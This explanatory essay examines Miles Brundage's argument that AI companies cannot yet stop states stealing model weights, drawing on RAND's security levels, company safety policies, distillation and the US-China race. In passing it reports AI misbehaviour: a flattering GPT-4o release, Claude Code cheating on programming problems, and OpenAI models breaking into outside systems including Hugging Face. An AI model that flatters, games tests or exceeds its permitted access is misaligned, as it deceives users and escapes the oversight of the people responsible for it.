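# Miles Brundage on AI company security and the theft of model weights

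## What can be stolen from an AI company, and how is protection graded?

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI on policy and on preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He left in October 2024 and later co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that wants outside auditors to check the safety and security claims of companies building the most capable AI models.

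Brundage also thinks AI companies can't yet stop a capable state from stealing their models, and he sees this as a reason against an unrestrained AI race with China. His argument depends on what a thief could take, and on the five-level security scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024.

### What a thief could take

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives good answers. By 2024, the weights of the largest models took up terabytes of storage.

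Thieves want a model's weights because training is the expensive part, and the developer has already paid for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout the numbers fit into), which the file itself may reveal. The thief can then use the model without monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

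Still, a thief who copies the file doesn't get the data centres that serve the model to millions of customers, the engineers who know why it works, or the next version, which the company may already be training. A state short of advanced chips might run a stolen model for its hackers and weapons designers but be unable to offer it to its whole economy.

A thief can also steal algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished knowledge of how to train and run strong models, such as a better training recipe, a way of cleaning data, or a trick that makes a model cheaper to run. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare this with the theft of weights. Stolen weights can be used at once, with no further research. A stolen method doesn't give the thief a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains later. Their example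 is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained it before publication could have made each later model much more usable. However, a method is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. The two losses also overlap somewhat, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

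A rival can also acquire a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation. It sends the model a great many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this to them. RAND includes distillation in its list of threats, but guarding the weights doesn't prevent it, because the rival doesn't need them. Companies can instead defend the public interface by watching for suspicious queries and capping how many one account can make.

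### RAND's five levels

By 2024, several AI companies had published policies that promised stronger security as their models became more dangerous. These policies often named the kind of attacker a model should withstand, but RAND thought they did not yet include concrete plans for achieving that. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company's precautions would stop the attacker it had named. RAND, with Sella Nevo as lead author, set out to give companies and policymakers a common scale for grading security.

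The team interviewed 32 experts, among them 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access. It then compiled 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system
- going around that system
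- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks
- physical entry
- compromised suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route in a single operation, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND then placed each defence in the lowest level whose matching attacker could plausibly use the route it blocks, and adjusted the levels over repeated rounds of consultation, with no strict formula. The scale is therefore organised expert judgement. Nobody has tested it, for example by attacking companies at different levels and counting the break-ins.

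Each level contains everything in the levels below it. The sizes in the table are rough upper limits for each class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; mandatory outside reviews |
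| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

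Confidential computing, one of the SL4 defences, keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read them. Another SL4 defence, the limit on outgoing data, works because the weights file is so large. Copying two terabytes through a link capped at one megabyte a second takes about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Ordinary text answers are small enough to fit through the same link easily.

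State attackers span more than one row of this table. SL4 should stop *most* of a leading state's standard operations, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 of those a year. SL5 concerns the few targets that such a state wants most. So "safe from China" might mean SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly China wants the model. RAND also words its claim more weakly for SL5, writing that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that one "could plausibly" claim as much for SL5. The feasibility scores are for a single operation, so a state that keeps trying has better odds than those scores.

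The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamental questions about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

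### The effort SL4 and SL5 would take

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Companies would first have to develop some of the SL5 measures, and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND wrote that some of this work "may require years".

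RAND's main text describes the effort of reaching SL4 more in terms of disruption than time. Companies would have to stop trusting ordinary hardware and software at the most sensitive points, possibly rearrange their data centres, and give up more productivity and convenience than they would for SL3. Confidential computing, which the experts overwhelmingly favoured, wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

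Nevo argued in a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be "years away" from managing it. He proposed a government-led programme that would end in government-owned SL5 data centres and cost tens of billions of dollars.

RAND set benchmarks but did not grade any company against them. It said the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warned that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial. Its experts understood that many organisations already had a good number of the measures in place, especially the lower-level ones. Anyone who puts a particular company at SL2 or SL3 is making their own estimate on RAND's scale, and that estimate needs its own evidence.

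### Why know-how is harder to guard

The 2024 scale covers only weights. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale, the insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5, which uses the same five classes of attacker. They drew on 20 experts and a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and list 44 routes of attack. Six are new, including getting secrets through former employees, coaxing them out of researchers in conversation, and reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

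Ideas are harder to protect than weights, partly because they are so much smaller. A thief has to move terabytes to steal a set of weights, but some of the most valuable ideas in the field fit into a few sentences. Workshop participants said that an idea like the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Slowing outgoing data works well for protecting weights but is useless against such a leak. A company can also keep its weights on a few guarded servers, whereas a training method exists in code, design documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who works with it, and it is only useful if many people do. The experts rated several ways of stealing ideas, including through former employees, as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, because they depend more on human and procedural failures inside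 the company than on the attacker's skill.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state with fewer chips could partly compensate by stealing better algorithms.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up the secrets so that no one person knows them all. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 makes the compartments formal and bans personal devices from AI research. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, and staff face strict travel rules and must report certain relationships. ISL5 rules out remote work on the protected secrets, bars anyone in a top compartment from the others, and includes living quarters on site. Such strict separation would make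 it hard to run a research company, because people often get results by combining ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted the need for shielded and soundproofed rooms, while most from intelligence thought them essential.

A company can choose different security levels for its model weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how. Such a company might prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights but still lose the know-how because an employee talks too freely.

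### SL5 since 2024

The most detailed attempt to specify SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. In March 2026 the group published version 0.1, the first draft, of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take a long time to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is also broader than RAND's 2024 benchmark, because it covers secret research and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the weights.

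In this design the company trains and develops its models on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models, run only approved and signed code, and physically limit how much data can leave. Each enclave sits in a single building, and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may make it infeasible to spread a training run over several distant sites.

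Current AI chips also don't fully meet the requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and the commercial security models for such chips don't cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. On its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force predicts that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research, which is the situation the draft standard is mainly meant for.

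RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, sets out a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models. RAND holds that proven technology is enough to build them today, which is a real advance on "currently not possible". The design requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But a company has to train a model somewhere else before moving it into such a facility, and the model could be stolen from there.

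In late 2026, SL5 still consists of drafts and designs. The agenda of a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for the less demanding SL3, and a data centre security framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft open for public comment, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and offers basic recommendations.

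## Can AI companies stop a state from stealing their models?

Brundage argues that AI companies can't yet stop a state from stealing their models. In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", he writes that the leading companies are "far from ready" to stop sophisticated state attackers from taking their intellectual property. He adds that RAND found them to be years away from a reliable defence, while the companies expect to build extremely capable systems within months to years. The chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

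If that is right, a lead in building AI doesn't last. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to adapt and run the models they steal. He also thinks there is little time to fix this. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

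The chapter covers many topics and has only a few sentences on security. Brundage bases his claim on the 2024 RAND report, a breach at OpenAI, a theft at Google and an announcement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### How good is the evidence?

Brundage's wording goes further than RAND's report, which did not grade companies or give a date by which they would be secure. The report's conclusion about SL5 does imply that every company was probably years from stopping a top-priority state operation. But "sophisticated state attackers" also run the more routine operations that SL4 is meant to stop. The report supports Brundage less on these, because RAND thought confidential computing, a central SL4 measure, was feasible in the near term. Nevo's later estimate of "years away" was for the United States as a whole.

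Later evidence fits Brundage's comparison of timelines fairly well. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote in a personal post that February, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching certain capabilities within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models had those capabilities. Even if the SL5 Task Force meets its target of 2028 or 2029, the defence may not be ready until after the models that need it.

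The OpenAI breach is weaker evidence. Brundage cites a July 2024 New York Times article in which Cade Metz reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the public or the FBI.

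The thief in the Google case was an employee, Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer. According to the US Justice Department, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in 2022, pasting their contents into a notes app on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Police arrested him in March 2024, so the date Brundage gives for the theft is that of the arrest. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres, but did not contain model weights.

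Both thieves took know-how, which Brundage expects companies to lose. Neither case was a known hacking operation by a state, but they show that much weaker attackers have succeeded, and a state with hundreds of specialists could presumably do at least as well. Still, model weights are much harder to reach than a staff forum, and the OpenAI hacker didn't reach them. Both thefts also happened before RAND published its scale, so they are a poor guide to defences in 2026. However, the public may never hear about a successful theft, and the OpenAI breach took more than a year to become public.

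Anthropic's announcement supports Brundage more directly, because the company did not claim that it could stop a state from stealing its models. On 22 May 2025 it said it had put its "ASL-3" protections in place. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale, which doesn't match RAND's. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the security part of ASL-3 meant that the weights were "highly protected" against non-state attackers.

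Anthropic had also narrowed the standard eight days earlier, according to the change history on its policy page (Anthropic 2026). The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for or coerced by a foreign government, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to stop insiders. RAND reasoned that defences against insiders also work against outsiders who have taken over an employee's laptop or can impersonate an employee.

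Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog still printed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It was concerned about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model to help them make weapons. It thought this more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's refusals) than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers, but it doesn't cover a foreign intelligence service, which might well start by recruiting an employee.

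Karnofsky later wrote that Anthropic's staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. He believed Anthropic probably met this less demanding version, and would have done so even without the limits on outgoing data that it had worked hard to install.

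### Why Brundage isn't a "security doomer"

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (March 2025), published six months before the chapter, Brundage argues against "security doomers", people who think AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it. He calls this view reasonable and spends much of the post explaining why people hold it.

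An attacker needs only one of many possible ways in to work, and states will spend heavily to find one. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and it worked even though Iran had taken security there very seriously. AI companies depend on software and hardware from many suppliers and change their systems constantly, and their employees complain about using a company phone.

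Brundage thinks the bigger drawback of strong security is that it slows companies down. When he wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of language model. A measure that halved the pace of research, or drove researchers to a rival, would be untenable for a company acting alone. Some traditional security methods could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. If American AI companies required every employee to have a security clearance, for example, they would lose many of the foreign researchers they rely on.

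Brundage proposes a more modest goal, the ability to protect the weights of the most important models very well when it matters. He would accept that many algorithmic secrets will get out, and he would leave many AI systems under ordinary security. He is also glad that some models are open to everyone.

Brundage focuses on weights partly because the file is so large that limits on outgoing data can slow a thief down. Hardly anyone needs direct access to the file, either. Customers only send questions and get answers, and most of a company's own researchers can work through software that lets them use or even retrain the model without copying it. Brundage also thinks it matters a great deal who has the best weights, even if the ideas behind them have spread, because most chips run finished models.

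In the data centre Brundage imagines, nobody could move the weights out unless several people approved it. Hardware and software at both ends of every cable would let through only certain kinds of data, perhaps up to a daily limit, and anything unusual would trigger a review. Armed guards would protect the site, and nobody could get near the chips without others watching. Well-funded teams would repeatedly try to break in. The operator could tighten or loosen these measures depending on how sensitive a model was. The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than building it again.

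Brundage wants governments, philanthropists and companies to share the work of lowering the cost of security. His priorities are confidential computing that can handle full-size models and free, well-documented software that lets employees use and retrain a model safely. Companies could then adapt a tested design instead of each building its own, as they do today.

Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the internet's root keys as proof that security sometimes works. Root keys are the secret numbers behind the system that lets a browser check it is talking to the real website. Stealing one could be worth billions of dollars, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them. The keys are the more useful comparison because a key can do its job without leaving the device that holds it. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI models. But a key is tiny and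 its device does one simple thing, whereas a large model runs across many chips and constantly produces text. RAND wrote that companies still needed more research and development before they could serve customers at SL5.

RAND's experts also argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data, which are central to Brundage's plan. Some thought these limits extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they didn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. Brundage writes that he has yet to see an argument that protecting weights this way is impossible, but nobody has shown that it works against a determined state either. RAND's August 2026 data centre design makes his plan more plausible for running finished models, though not for training them.

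### Are the weights worth the trouble?

A sceptic can accept all of Brundage's engineering and still object that model weights are the wrong thing to protect. Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, predicts that protecting weights will become less important as models improve. He compares it to earlier efforts to control Unix source code, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films. The comparison is a bit loose, because record companies sold music to millions of people who could copy it, while an AI company can let millions of people use a model without giving them its weights.

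A harder problem for Brundage is whether stolen weights are worth much. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee points out that a thief would struggle to make money selling access to a stolen model, because the original company can serve it more cheaply. The weights also reveal little about how to build the next model. And if free models are only a couple of months behind the best ones, a thief gains little by stealing the best. The lag may be longer in some fields. The biosecurity group SecureBio estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about eight months behind the leading closed models in biology, as reported in Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* (August 2026).

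Banerjee makes an exception for models that a company uses internally and hasn't released. Suppose such a model made AI research five times faster. A state that stole it could speed up its own research by the same amount and might overtake the country it stole from. The argument from free models fails in this case because there is no free model to use instead. Brundage likewise says that some weights will always be worth protecting, whatever one thinks of the rest.

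Distillation gives a rival another way to benefit from a model without stealing its weights. In 2025 Brundage thought people sometimes overstated its effect. He had not seen conclusive proof that the Chinese company DeepSeek had partly distilled its R1 model from an OpenAI model, and even if it had, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best on various tests. Newer evidence is more worrying. Transformer reported on a paper about a flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that exposed their models' full reasoning, the step-by-step working they produce before an answer. The companies had encrypted this text because it makes distillation much more effective. Researchers first reported the flaw in May 2026, and it was still unfixed in August. The paper also offered evidence, which its authors called "suggestive but inconclusive", that Chinese companies had used this kind of reasoning to improve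 Kimi K3 and another model, GLM-5.2.

For more practical reasons, Karnofsky isn't sure that securing weights should come first. He still considers it extremely important, and he takes responsibility for having stressed it in the past, but he now has a better sense of how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers. He also worries that Anthropic's focus on weights led it to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attacks. Brundage's plan carries the same risk, although he says that companies need normal security too.

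### What the companies promise

No AI company appears to have answered Brundage directly, though he thanks Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, for comments on the doomer post. The companies have addressed the same question in their safety policies.

Anthropic has been the most explicit, and in February 2026 it stepped back from its earlier position. Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible way to make weights safe from state-backed programmes in the time the old policy seemed to allow. Anthropic would have had to pause development, possibly for years, or prioritise security so heavily that the effect was similar. If the best-resourced states made weights a top target, he wrote, the measures needed would be "extreme" and seemed incompatible, in the near term, with being "a high-velocity AI development company". He was speaking for himself, but he had led the work on the new policy.

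Anthropic's official explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was milder. It said that some measures Anthropic had once envisaged, such as making its models highly robust against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. Karnofsky and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* both point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger very burdensome requirements for the company.

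Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also promises that once models can automate AI research, it will complete "moonshot" projects, which explore unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says it had started two of these by April 2026. SL4 is only a recommendation for the industry, and it applies to models that could automate AI research or stand in for the world's few experts in designing new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic would delay its most capable models to meet that standard if it had a clear lead, and to match its competitors if all of them had strong protections. Otherwise, it makes no firm promise to stop a state from stealing its models.

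Even SL4 may be too low. *The Checklist*, an earlier essay about what AI safety would require, proposed that security for models that begin to transform the world should stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. One reader replied that this was roughly SL4, and that states would want such a model badly enough to mount the attacks the standard left out.

OpenAI was vaguer in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework listed security practices for models with "High" capabilities but didn't specify which attackers they should stop, and it put off setting a standard for "Critical" models. In August 2026, Transformer reported, OpenAI's unreleased Astra model may have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company delayed the release, tightened its security controls and paused some internal use. These were real sacrifices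 for a company in a hurry, but outsiders can't tell from them which attackers the new controls would stop.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend security from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest level for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. It addressed these recommendations to the industry and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. As Brundage's chapter notes, all three companies said in their 2025 policies that they might relax their safeguards if others relaxed theirs.

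Outsiders have had to rely on informed guesses about the security level that companies have actually reached. The speaker in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of them at SL2 or SL3 and thought SL5 could take five years of research and development. That agrees with Brundage, but it is one person's judgement from two years ago, and companies have strengthened their security since. Karnofsky's view that Anthropic probably met the lower reading of ASL-3 is more recent, but he works there.

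Outsiders may not learn when a defence has failed. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legislation that would help a little. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have the law class the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

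## What does weak security mean for a race with China?

Brundage uses the security gap to argue about how the United States should compete with China. His argument runs through several parts of his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, but it comes down to six steps:

1. Companies and countries expect large rewards for being first to build more capable AI.
2. Making AI safe and secure takes time.
3. Companies that fear falling behind therefore cut corners, on security as well as safety.
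4. A capable state can then steal what they have built.
5. So a lead that a country gains by hurrying may not last.
6. The thief may also use the stolen system more recklessly or maliciously than its developer would have.

Brundage says competition has many benefits, but he thinks that without common rules on safety and security it will probably end in an international crisis. One possibility is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human can step in. Another is a pre-emptive attack on a country that seems about to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. Theft adds to these dangers because it gives more actors access to the newest systems, and because a country that can't protect its lead has less time to be careful.

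### Do companies cut corners?

Brundage's main evidence, apart from weak security itself, is how quickly companies release new models. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks, whereas in 2023 they sometimes held a finished model back for many months. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, and Brundage accepts that companies have become better at testing. But he argues that if better testing explained all of the speed-up, companies would fix more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems. A company with more time might have missed these faults too, so they are weak evidence at best.

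He also cites the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards if a competitor does. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. There is a reasonable case for such a clause, since one company's caution does less good once a similar system is available elsewhere. However, a company under pressure would be deciding for itself whether its reason for relaxing safeguards was valid.

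OpenAI may revise the 2025 version of its clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation, but by August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic has moved further in the direction Brundage feared. GovAI explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the main change was that Anthropic no longer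 promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Companies don't always give in to this pressure. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August 2026 after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, eWeek reported. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since called for slower development, following several incidents, including one in which 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, which is close to Brundage's view of the incentives.

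### What would a theft leave of a lead?

Brundage doesn't say how much of a lead would disappear after a theft. That would depend on how soon the rival stole the weights and how long it took to get the model running. In an invented example, an American company finishes a model on 1 January, and a Chinese rival would need another twelve months to build one as good. At the end of January the rival steals the weights, and two months later it has the model running on its own chips. The American company's lead has shrunk from twelve months to three.

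The American company still has five times as many chips. If it can run 50,000 copies of the model, each doing the work of one programmer, the rival can run only 10,000. This difference matters a lot for an economy or a research programme, but much less for a single cyberattack.

On 1 July the American company finishes its next model. The rival would normally need twelve months to match it, but suppose that using the stolen January model in its own research cuts this to nine.

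| What the rival steals | American lead on the January model | American lead on the July model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 12 months |
| The January model only | 3 months | 9 months |
| Both models | 3 months | 3 months |

Better security after the first theft would therefore win back most of the lead. But if the stolen model were very good at AI research, the rival might save much more than three months.

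Suppose the American company wants to test the July model for six months before using it widely. It can do this and stay ahead if its lead is nine or twelve months, but with a lead of three months it has to choose between finishing the tests and staying ahead. A theft would thus put the company under more pressure to cut corners, including on the security that might prevent the next theft.

Brundage agrees that a thief's access to chips matters. In *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid* (June 2025), he writes that stealing the weights of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, would help someone set up a rogue version of OpenAI's service but wouldn't be enough on its own, because even the biggest companies struggle to find the hardware to meet demand.

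In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that if very powerful AI arrives soon, China will steal the key early models, including ones that can fully replace human experts. The two countries would then differ mainly in their chips, how quickly they could adapt a stolen model, and how well they used it. Greenblatt thinks chips would matter most, because the AI systems themselves could help with the rest. He therefore expects the United States to keep an advantage despite the theft, as long as it has more chips, and he wants export controls to cover chips for running models as well as chips for training them. He also expects that the United States would steal China's models if China were ahead and kept them closed.

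### Why Brundage expects no monopoly anyway

Brundage also argues against expecting a lasting American lead for reasons that don't depend on theft. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, whose quality alarmed American investors and policymakers. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* (February 2025), Brundage argues that building such systems takes only "scale and skill", meaning computing power and data worth millions to billions of dollars, and dozens to hundreds of very talented scientists and engineers.

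At OpenAI, Brundage saw others match each of the company's advances within a few years at most, and usually within months. They typically spent much less because they could build on published research. China has the skilled people, and it will have more chips over time, including more of its own. Brundage concludes that the United States has no secret ingredient it can protect forever.

In *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, he adds that AI ability comes in degrees, so there is no threshold that only one country can cross. A country with worse algorithms can sometimes get the same result by using more computing power. Ideas also spread even when very little is disclosed. OpenAI revealed almost nothing about how o1 worked, yet its announcement set off research projects in many countries, including the work that led to R1. Hardware spreads more slowly, because making advanced chips requires getting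 a vast number of ideas right.

Brundage and Werner (2025) also argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that ten times as much computing power gives much less than ten times the performance, so a country with more chips can't count on its lead continuing to grow.

Brundage still wants the United States to compete. In the R1 post he calls well-enforced export controls on AI chips "more important than ever", and he wants the government to give the office that runs them enough money and technical support. Reasoning models need a lot of computing power every time someone uses them, which makes a chip shortage a bigger problem. Brundage and Werner think the controls have slowed China down, even though the controls have also pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. But Brundage and Werner expect the controls only to delay China in getting very powerful AI.

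Brundage and Werner worry about how China would react to an all-out American push for supremacy. If China's leaders thought American AI threatened their rule, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or put the country's resources behind a single AI company. Brundage and Werner also doubt that the United States could build power plants and other energy infrastructure as fast as China.

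Mowshowitz largely agreed with Brundage's early comments on R1, a few days before Brundage published the post. His biggest disagreement was that he feared America would overreact out of nationalism, as well as foolishly give up export controls. Brundage expressed much of the same fear in his article with Werner three months later. Mowshowitz also thought the view that AI companies have no lasting advantages went too far, and he expected limited access to chips to hold DeepSeek back.

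So far, Chinese companies have stayed close. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. This fits Brundage's prediction, but scale and skill may not be the whole explanation.

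### How much does China copy through distillation?

In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of copying American models. The companies have allegedly extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, in millions of exchanges with models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, they used "transfer stations", grey-market middlemen that help them get around regional restrictions and make requests harder to trace. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked.

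The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and believe the Chinese government probably knows about it. They write that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Even an American company at SL5 could lose part of its lead this way, as long as it let customers use the model.

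It is harder to say how big that part is. Companies train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion can't supply most of a model's knowledge, although well-chosen ones could help a great deal late in training. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 can't explain the success that Brundage was writing about.

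Both governments also have a stake in the answer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusation as part of a new round of technology controls.

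If the agencies are right, Brundage has even more reason to think that leads don't last. But his explanation becomes weaker, because Chinese companies would owe some of their success to American models and might fall further behind if they lost access to them. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made a similar point in April. He argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting and stopping distillation.

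### What does protecting the weights buy?

One reason to spend billions on protecting weights, even if China will build very powerful AI anyway, is to gain time. In the example above, protecting the second model left the American company nine months ahead instead of three, which was enough to finish its tests.

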